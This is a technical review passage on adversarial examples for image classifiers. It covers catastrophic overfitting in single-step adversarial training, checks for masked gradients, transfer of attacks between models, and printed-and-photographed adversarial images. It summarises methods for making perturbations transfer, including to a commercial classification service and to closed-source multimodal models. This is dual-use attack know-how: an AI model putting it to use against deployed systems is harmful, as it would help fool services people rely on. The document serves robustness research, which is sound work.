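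Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets of up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) searched along FGSM's direction instead of across the whole perturbation budget. They tested 100 perturbation lengths for each image and counted the images that the network classified correctly with no perturbation and at full length, but wrongly at some length in between. Multi-step training produced no such images. In single-step training, they appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. They disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when the network recovered its robustness, and returned when its robustness collapsed again.

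The direction was therefore still harmful on these images, but FGSM's step went past the part of the ray where the network misclassified them. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a related pattern, in which the average loss rose steadily with FGSM's perturbation size in a PGD-trained network but not in an FGSM-trained one.

### Is the fixed length or the fixed direction to blame?

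Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the perturbation's fixed length rather than its direction. They compute one direction, test several lengths along it, and train on the shortest perturbation that causes an error, or on the full-length one if none does. This line search prevented the collapse in their experiments.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem, which they call "epsilon overfitting", more broadly to large perturbations that vary too little in size or direction. When they tested a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255, its accuracy against FGSM dropped sharply at some perturbation sizes, such as 2/255, but stayed high at others, such as 6/255.

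The successful line search and PGD training both use the current network to look for inputs where it errs. The line search tests different lengths, and PGD recomputes the direction. A fixed length can't fully explain the collapse, because the PGD networks trained only on perturbations with every component at ±ε didn't collapse. Varying the length isn't enough to prevent failure either. Kurakin and colleagues varied ε at random on ImageNet, and their network still failed against iterative attacks.

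Teymourian and colleagues' own remedy fits this explanation. It estimates how far along FGSM's direction the loss will keep rising. Suppose the slope of the loss along that direction is s₀ at the start and s₁ after a step of α₀. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the loss peaks at

α = α₀ / (1 − s₁/s₀)

With the paper's α₀ of 0.02, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255, if the slope halves. The method estimates this length from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradients. It then draws a random step between zero and that length for each component.

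On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the adaptive length mattered far more than the random draw. The full method kept 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 45.35% without the random draw and 17.23% without the adaptive length.

### Why training doesn't recover, and what helps

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that, before the collapse, a few training perturbations start to lower the loss instead of raising it. Its remedy penalises changes in these "abnormal" examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, which describes the effect of the collapse more than its cause.

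*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. If FGSM's perturbation acts as the trigger, the collapse resembles label leaking. That would also explain why a collapsed network can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on unperturbed images.

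*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most useful account of why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

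Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Since the loss hardly changes along this path, training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

Pan's remedy adds penalties that keep the network's outputs similar for an image and its perturbed version. Training still uses one gradient per perturbation, but after each epoch the method tests the network on a small validation set with ten-step PGD, which recomputes the direction at each step. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best level, the method replaces the weights with their running average.

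This table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, from results Pan collected. For each training run, the benchmark uses the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a late collapse doesn't reduce the score to zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
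| Line search by Kim and colleagues | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The line search scores only about a point higher than plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, so choosing a better length can prevent a collapse without making the network very robust. Pan's method matches PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and does slightly better on the other two datasets. It took 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two for PGD. Good single-step training can therefore rival multi-step training, at least on these small images.

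Pan's evidence for the resets is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Only one of the four runs needed the resets. That run finished at 50.61%, but with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%. The resets also fail with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

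A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. On PathMNIST, training with the penalty on abnormal examples gave 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for the adaptive-length method of Teymourian and colleagues. The results were much closer on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, at 17.18% with the penalty and 18.56% with the adaptive-length method. The adaptive-length method doesn't clip its perturbations to the test budget, so some of its advantage may come from training on larger perturbations.

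Engineers can also watch for warning signs of a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the resulting adversarial example, which the weight update provides with almost no extra computation. In one run, the cosine between the two began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes an older remedy, which switches to PGD training when a collapse begins and returns to FGSM once the network recovers.

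### Checking for masked gradients

At equal budgets, a recomputed-direction attack should cause at least as many errors as a fixed-direction one, because the attacker can always include FGSM's perturbation among the candidates. If FGSM causes more errors, either the gradients are masked or the iterative attack has poor settings. In the earlier *AttackBench* results, one library's BIM had poor settings and did worse than a one-gradient search on an undefended model. Before drawing conclusions about a model, a tester should run the attack on an undefended network, where it ought to succeed almost every time.

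The simplest check on the model itself is to run an attack with more steps. Pan found that during a collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network. Starting from the original image, three steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255, so the weaker attack was limited by distance as well as by its gradients. Random restarts help when the gradient is misleading only near the original image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested each image from 10 starts with 50 gradients per start, for a total of 500.

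A tester should also try FGSM at several step lengths, because the full step can jump over errors. Gradient-free attacks, such as the random search in AutoAttack, are a more independent check because misleading gradients can't affect them. If such an attack finds errors that a long PGD run missed, masking is a likely cause. On Pan's networks, adding the random search and one other attack to APGD changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

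A network's gradients can be masked even when iterative attacks beat single-step ones, as they usually do. On the Inception v3 trained by Kurakin and colleagues, the iterative least-likely-class attack caused errors on 98.5% of images and its single-step version on 26.1%, although the network's gradients were badly masked. A very large gap between the two after adversarial training is a warning sign, since FGSM and PGD reached almost the same loss on the CIFAR-10 network before it collapsed. Even ten-step PGD can miss a failure. In one of Pan's runs, validation accuracy under that attack stayed high although the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

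## Transfer to other models and through a camera

An iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one model's gradients and to exact pixel values. This may help little when the attacker has to fool a different model, or a model that sees a printed copy of the image through a camera. In early ImageNet tests of both, FGSM's perturbations remained effective more often than iterative ones. Later experiments showed that at least part of the difference came from the number of steps the iterative attacks took and the length of their perturbations.

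### The first transfer rates

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet classifiers. Two were Inception v3 models with different random starting weights, the third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was Inception v4. They perturbed 1,000 images on a source model at a budget of 16 out of 255 and kept the images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that a second model also misclassified.

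The table averages their results over the models. The last column covers all 1,000 images, including those that did not fool the source.

| Attack | Error on the source | Transfer rate | Error on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The more often an attack fooled the source network, the less often its successful examples transferred to other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this may be because iterative methods overfit the source network's parameters, but they did not test this explanation.

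The transfer rate exaggerates FGSM's advantage because it counts only images that fool the source model. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, presumably the easiest to attack, and other models are more likely to fail on those too. Over all the images, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks from 15 points to 5. From one copy of Inception v3 to the other, the rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for the basic iterative method.

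FGSM's lead is clearer in top-5 error, which averaged 26% on the other models with FGSM and 17% with the basic iterative method. FGSM therefore pushed the true class out of the other models' top five predictions more often.

The least-likely-class method did badly on every measure. Inception v3 gets about 22% of images wrong without an attack, so an error rate of 31% means that few perturbations transferred. But this attack aims at one class, usually a very dissimilar one, so the poor transfer may be caused by its objective rather than its use of many gradients. A transfer test of the single-step version would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

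Perturbation size mattered much more for transfer than for fooling the source model. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model rose by more than 20%.

### Does iteration overfit the source model?

Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the source models as the training data. Near an image, a network can have small regions of error that other networks lack. An attack that follows every new gradient may end up in one of these regions, just as a model trained on too little data may fit chance patterns in its training set.

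If this is right, iterative attacks should transfer better when the attacker uses more source models. Dong and colleagues tested this on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images that all of them classified correctly, a budget of 16 out of 255 and ten steps. To attack several models at once, they averaged the models' class scores and differentiated the loss of the average. These are the mean success rates on models that the attack had not used:

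| Attack | One source model | Three source models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 78.8% |

I-FGSM beat FGSM on only two of the twelve pairs of models when the gradients came from one source model, but on all four held-out models when they came from three. Recomputing the direction therefore helped a great deal with several source models, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

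Their other evidence is weaker. I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 on Inception v3. But their algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, so adding steps also made each one shorter.

### Interactions between pixels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, offer a more mathematical account. They treat the perturbed pixels, or regions of pixels, as players in a cooperative game whose reward is the increase in the loss. Let v(S) be the increase when the attacker perturbs only the pixels in the set S. The interaction between pixels a and b is

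I(a, b) = average over S of [ v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S) ]

where S ranges over sets that contain neither pixel. The interaction is positive if changing both pixels raises the loss by more than the two separate changes combined. For a linear loss it is always zero.

They then approximate the loss by a quadratic function. The sum of all the interactions becomes δᵀHδ, where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The sum is therefore large when the perturbation lies along directions of strong curvature.

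A multi-step attack favours exactly those directions. Suppose the gradient has a component γ along a direction with curvature λ, and β is the total step size. One step moves the input by βγ along that direction. Infinitely many tiny steps with the same total move it by

γ · (exp(βλ) − 1) / λ

Suppose β = 1 and the gradient has components of 1 along two directions, whose curvatures are 2 and 0. One step gives the perturbation (1, 1). Many tiny steps give (3.19, 1), or (1.35, 0.42) after shrinking to the same length as the single-step perturbation. At that length, the interactions sum to 2 for the single-step attack and about 3.6 for the multi-step attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the multi-step sum is never smaller than the single-step sum, whether the attacks have equal total step size or equal L2 length.

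The link from interactions to transfer also assumes that different networks use similar visual evidence for the same class but usually disagree about which class ranks second. If the source ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack pushes the picture towards "dog", which may achieve little on a target that ranks "horse" second. A perturbation that raises the scores of many wrong classes more evenly should transfer better, and the paper shows that more balanced predictions among the wrong classes go with smaller interactions.

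This argument is less general than the paper's title implies. It assumes a quadratic loss and infinitely small steps, and it ignores clipping and the sign function, which changes a perturbation considerably. It also assumes that the perturbation hardly changes which units are active. In a ReLU network, this leaves only the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, so with two classes the single-step and multi-step attacks would give the same perturbation at equal length. The theory describes how an attack shifts its weight among wrong classes, but it leaves out how the gradient changes direction in a real network as units switch on or off during an iterative attack.

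Their experiment avoids some of these simplifications. They attacked 50 ImageNet images on two ResNets and two DenseNets, stopped every attack at the same L2 length, and transferred the perturbations from each family to the other. Perturbations with larger interactions reduced the target model's margin less. But the attacks differed in their settings and were all iterative, so the result supports the link between interactions and transfer more than the claim that multi-step attacks transfer worse.

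### When I-FGSM overtakes FGSM

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) challenge that claim in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and varied the step size and the number of steps separately. I-FGSM's transfer improved with more steps at a constant step size, and with larger steps at a constant number of steps, especially when there were few steps. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. They conclude that its earlier poor results came from using too few steps rather than too many.

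The transfer rate rose closely with the L2 length of the perturbation, but length can't fully explain it. Except where clipping or zero gradients shorten it, FGSM's perturbation already has the greatest L2 length that the L∞ limit allows. So once I-FGSM's transfer rate overtakes FGSM's, I-FGSM must have found a direction that is also better for the target model. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that multi-step perturbations transfer worse at equal length.

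The usual settings make an iterative perturbation shorter than an FGSM one. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a component whose gradient is positive at seven steps and negative at three ends at 6.4/255, while FGSM would move it by 16/255. If this happened to every component, the iterative perturbation would be 40% as long as the FGSM one. With steps of 4/255 and the same mix of signs, the component moves by an average of 1.6/255 per step, so it reaches the 16/255 limit after about ten steps and then stays near it, because clipping prevents it from going further.

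A comparison with newer results shows how much the settings can matter. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also tested attacks from a ResNet-50 at the same budget, using ten steps of 1.6/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. The table compares their success rates with those of Zhang, Benz and colleagues, who used 20 steps of 4/255.

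| Target | FGSM (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | I-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6/255 (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | I-FGSM, 20 steps of 4/255 (Zhang, Benz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 77.3% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 34.8% |

The studies may differ in network weights and image processing, and one used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Even so, the same algorithm does much worse than FGSM with one pair of settings and better than FGSM with the other.

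An experimenter could isolate the effect of direction by running I-FGSM until its transfer stops improving, then setting each component of the perturbation to +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Both perturbations would then have the same length, so any remaining difference in transfer would come from their signs.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues also measured how far an attack pushes the true class down the target's ranking of 1,000 classes. With cross-entropy loss, the true class fell to an average rank of 34 on DenseNet-121. They then subtracted the average cross-entropy over all classes from this loss, so that the attack pushes the true class down and all the wrong classes up equally, wherever the image currently lies. The average rank became 72, which fits the idea that pushing the wrong classes up equally transfers better. But the success rate, which counts any misclassification, barely changed, from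 75.4% to 75.8%.

### Carlini-Wagner and the confidence setting

Perturbation length is also the main difficulty in judging how well Carlini-Wagner transfers. With the confidence κ at 0, the perturbation only just reaches the source model's decision boundary, so a target model whose boundary is slightly further away will still classify the image correctly. A higher κ pushes the image further past the source's boundary, so it can cross the target's boundary as well.

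Suppose the source has the original two-component margin from the earlier examples, and the target's margin is 0.3 higher everywhere. At κ = 0, the perturbation (0.275, 0.083) brings the source's margin to zero but leaves the target's at 0.3, so it doesn't transfer. At κ = 1, the perturbation (0.459, 0.138) gives margins of −1 and −0.7, and both models err. In this example, any κ above 0.3 is enough for the perturbation to transfer.

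But the perturbation at κ = 1 is 67% longer and points the same way, so the improvement comes entirely from the added length. The lengthened DeepFool perturbations described earlier behaved similarly on a modified AlexNet. If a target model's boundary lies in a different direction, a higher κ may help much less.

Dong and colleagues say that optimisation-based attacks such as Carlini-Wagner transfer poorly, as iterative attacks do. They left optimisation-based attacks out of their tables because these don't directly control the size of the perturbation. A fair test would plot Carlini-Wagner's transfer rate against perturbation length as the confidence parameter κ rises, and compare it with the rates of other attacks at the same lengths.

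The Carlini-Wagner loss transfers fairly well when the perturbation's length is controlled. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used its difference of scores in I-FGSM, and 76.5% of the resulting images fooled DenseNet-121, about the same as with cross-entropy. However, the true class fell only to an average rank of 15, because this loss pushes the image towards the closest wrong class.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients

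For a small perturbation of L2 length ρ, the target's loss rises by approximately

ρ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between g and the perturbation. For FGM, this is the angle between the two models' gradients. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, treat it as the fundamental quantity in transfer and support this with experiments in which they trained pairs of models jointly.

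The formula also shows why transfer can be stronger from one model to another than in reverse. The angle between the two gradients is the same whichever model is the source, but their lengths can differ. Adam and colleagues use this difference to explain asymmetric transfer between models of the same architecture.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that different models' gradients are orthogonal, although their decision boundaries align well. A perturbation along one model's gradient can still transfer to another model if the angle between the gradients is slightly less than 90° and the perturbation is long. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every component by 16/255 gives an L2 length of 24.3. If the perturbation's cosine with the target model's gradient is 0.05, an angle of 87°, it moves the image by 1.2 along that gradient. That is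 more than the L2 budget of 1.0 in the ResNet-50 experiment described earlier. A random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003.

The same paper reports attacks on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-classification service whose model and training data were unknown to the attackers and whose labels differed considerably from ImageNet's. Both targeted and untargeted adversarial images transferred, which the paper describes as the first documented success of both kinds against such a service. The paper also proposed computing perturbations on several source models together, an approach that Dong and colleagues later combined with momentum.

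### What momentum and input diversity change

In Dong and colleagues' tests, adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its average transfer from a single source model. Transfer was highest with a decay factor μ of about 1.

To explain the improvement, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbation steps, averaged over 1,000 images. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, which fits their argument that a steadier direction helps the attack escape poor local maxima. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier steps add up to a perturbation with a larger L2 norm.

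The similarity alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because momentum produces it almost automatically. If every new gradient were unrelated to the one before, I-FGSM's successive steps would have a cosine near zero. But with μ = 1, MI-FGSM's ninth and tenth steps would use running totals that share nine gradients, and for normally distributed entries, the signs of those totals would have a cosine of about 0.8.

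Input diversity changes the image before the model processes it. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes the image, pads it to a constant size and computes the gradient through this altered version. The direction then depends less on the exact position of each pixel. Wang, Ge and colleagues combined this method with MI-FGSM, so comparing the two isolates its effect. The table shows mean success rates on seven ordinary models other than the source, and on five defences:

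| Attack | Ordinary models | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| MEF, which looks for flat regions of high loss | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS, which uses many transformations and random perturbations | 96.5% | 82.0% |

In many of these improvements, the attacker combines several gradients before taking a step. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that other models share and an unrelated part specific to one point, transformation or model. Averaging N gradients then shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of √N. If the shared part is a quarter as long as the unrelated part, a single gradient is 76° from the shared direction, and the average of 16 is 45° from it. Real gradients from neighbouring points aren't independent, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

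FGSM cannot do this, and I-FGSM follows each of its gradients separately, which could make it more vulnerable than FGSM to the unrelated parts of those gradients.

Other methods change how the attack scales its steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive rule to eight momentum attacks, including MI-FGSM, and reports higher transfer in general. Earlier adaptive methods have not always done well in independent tests. In the 2026 benchmark, a method based on the Adam optimiser averaged 36.3% over all models, including the source, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several attacks fail to beat older methods, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

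### How many steps researchers use now

Recent papers have no standard number of steps. For untargeted attacks, the 2026 benchmark uses ten steps of 1.6/255, which is still a common setting, so its low figure for I-FGSM is open to the objection by Zhang, Benz and colleagues. For targeted attacks, it uses 300 steps.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses a much smaller perturbation budget, 4/255. It runs attacks without momentum for 200 steps, warning that stopping too early underestimates many of them, but runs momentum attacks for only ten because they get worse with more. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found instead that momentum attacks improved with more steps and then levelled off. The different perturbation budgets may explain the disagreement.

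*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its attack's transfer to ordinary models rose quickly up to about seven steps and only slightly afterwards. By default, the attack samples 20 points around the image at each step, so seven of its steps use far more information than seven steps of I-FGSM.

The largest recent step counts come from targeted attacks on commercial systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests six commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4, using 100 pairs of source and target images for each. Success rates rose on every model, from a mean of 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300.

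Steps beyond 300 did not help consistently. Success fell to 82.5% at 400 steps and was 84.5% at 500. The fall at 400 appeared on all six models, which hints at mild overfitting, but a 3-point drop over 600 attempts is also close to what chance could produce. The attack aligns the image's internal features with those of a target image, so it is very different from I-FGSM. But its success rose by 16 points between 100 and 300 steps, which shows that iteration does not always harm transfer.

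### Printed and photographed images

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a model after being printed and photographed. They computed the perturbations on Inception v3 and tested the photographs on the same network, so the experiment did not test transfer between models.

They printed pairs of original and perturbed images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop out each picture. They took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance, so that small variations could disturb the perturbations.

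For each attack and budget, they used 102 randomly chosen images. They also ran a prefiltered test, with 102 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. They measured the loss of adversarial effect with the destruction rate:

d = (images that the attack turned from right to wrong and the photograph turned back to right) / (images that the attack turned from right to wrong)

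At a budget of 16 out of 255, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Error on digital images | Error on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 63.6% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.6% | 51.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 99.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks by error rate. The least-likely-class method caused the most errors on digital files and the fewest on photographs, while FGSM's error rate hardly changed.

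The camera also caused some errors without any perturbation. In these three tests, the network misclassified between 20% and 29% of the photographs of unperturbed images. An attack counts as surviving even if the camera alone would have caused the misclassification, so the destruction rate understates how much of the perturbation's effect was lost.

The rates for FGSM and the basic iterative method on random images are based on only about 50 images. A difference of 28 points is unlikely to be chance even in a sample this small, but the rates at a budget of 4, 46.7% and 52.4%, are too close to rank the attacks.

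Kurakin and colleagues attribute the result to the subtlety of iterative perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily. The prefiltered images, which had confident wrong answers, support this explanation. They survived better than random images under FGSM but worse under the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels that a photograph doesn't preserve.

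Perturbation length could again explain FGSM's advantage, because the iterative attacks used the same short steps as in the tests on digital images. The experiment did not compare perturbations of equal L2 length, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from direction.

Kurakin and colleagues digitally altered 1,000 adversarial images to find out which disturbances mattered. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for iterative methods. FGSM examples were the most resistant overall. Blur and compression remove fine detail, which fits the explanation that iterative perturbations depend on it.

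They also showed printed adversarial images to a phone app that used a different classifier, and the app gave wrong labels. This demonstrated transfer between models and through a camera together, but they did not measure a success rate.

### Attacks built to withstand disturbance

None of the attacks in the photograph experiment took the camera into account. An attacker can do so by computing the gradient through simulated changes to the image and maximising the average loss over them:

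maximise the average of L(T(x + δ), y) over random transformations T

The attacker still recomputes the direction, but a perturbation that works only at exact pixel values now scores poorly. Kurakin and colleagues expected this kind of attack to succeed more often than theirs. They also described work from the same year by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, who used an iterative optimiser with extra terms to make printed patterns on glasses frames fool face-recognition systems.

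Input diversity uses the same idea for transfer. The 2026 benchmark allows a digital comparison, because one of its defences, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model before classification. Like a camera, this can destroy fine perturbations, although it doesn't reproduce printing, lighting or perspective. The perturbations come from a ResNet-50, so the rates below reflect both transfer and survival:

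| Attack | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 13.3% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 19.9% |
| MI-FGSM with smoothed gradients | 32.3% |
| MEF | 44.3% |
| OPS | 88.9% |

FGSM again did better than I-FGSM, and here it also beat MI-FGSM, which transfers better to ordinary models. Smoothing the gradient makes neighbouring pixels change together, so the perturbation has less fine detail. Smoothing did worse than input diversity on every ordinary model but better against DiffPure, so how well a perturbation survives disturbance is partly separate from how well it transfers between models.

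The loss also affects how well an iterative perturbation withstands noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the adversarial images from their 20-step attack and classified them again with the source model. The average rank of the true class went from 753 to 71 with cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 with their balanced loss. The noise removed most of the effect in both cases, but more of it remained with the balanced loss, which was the stronger attack.
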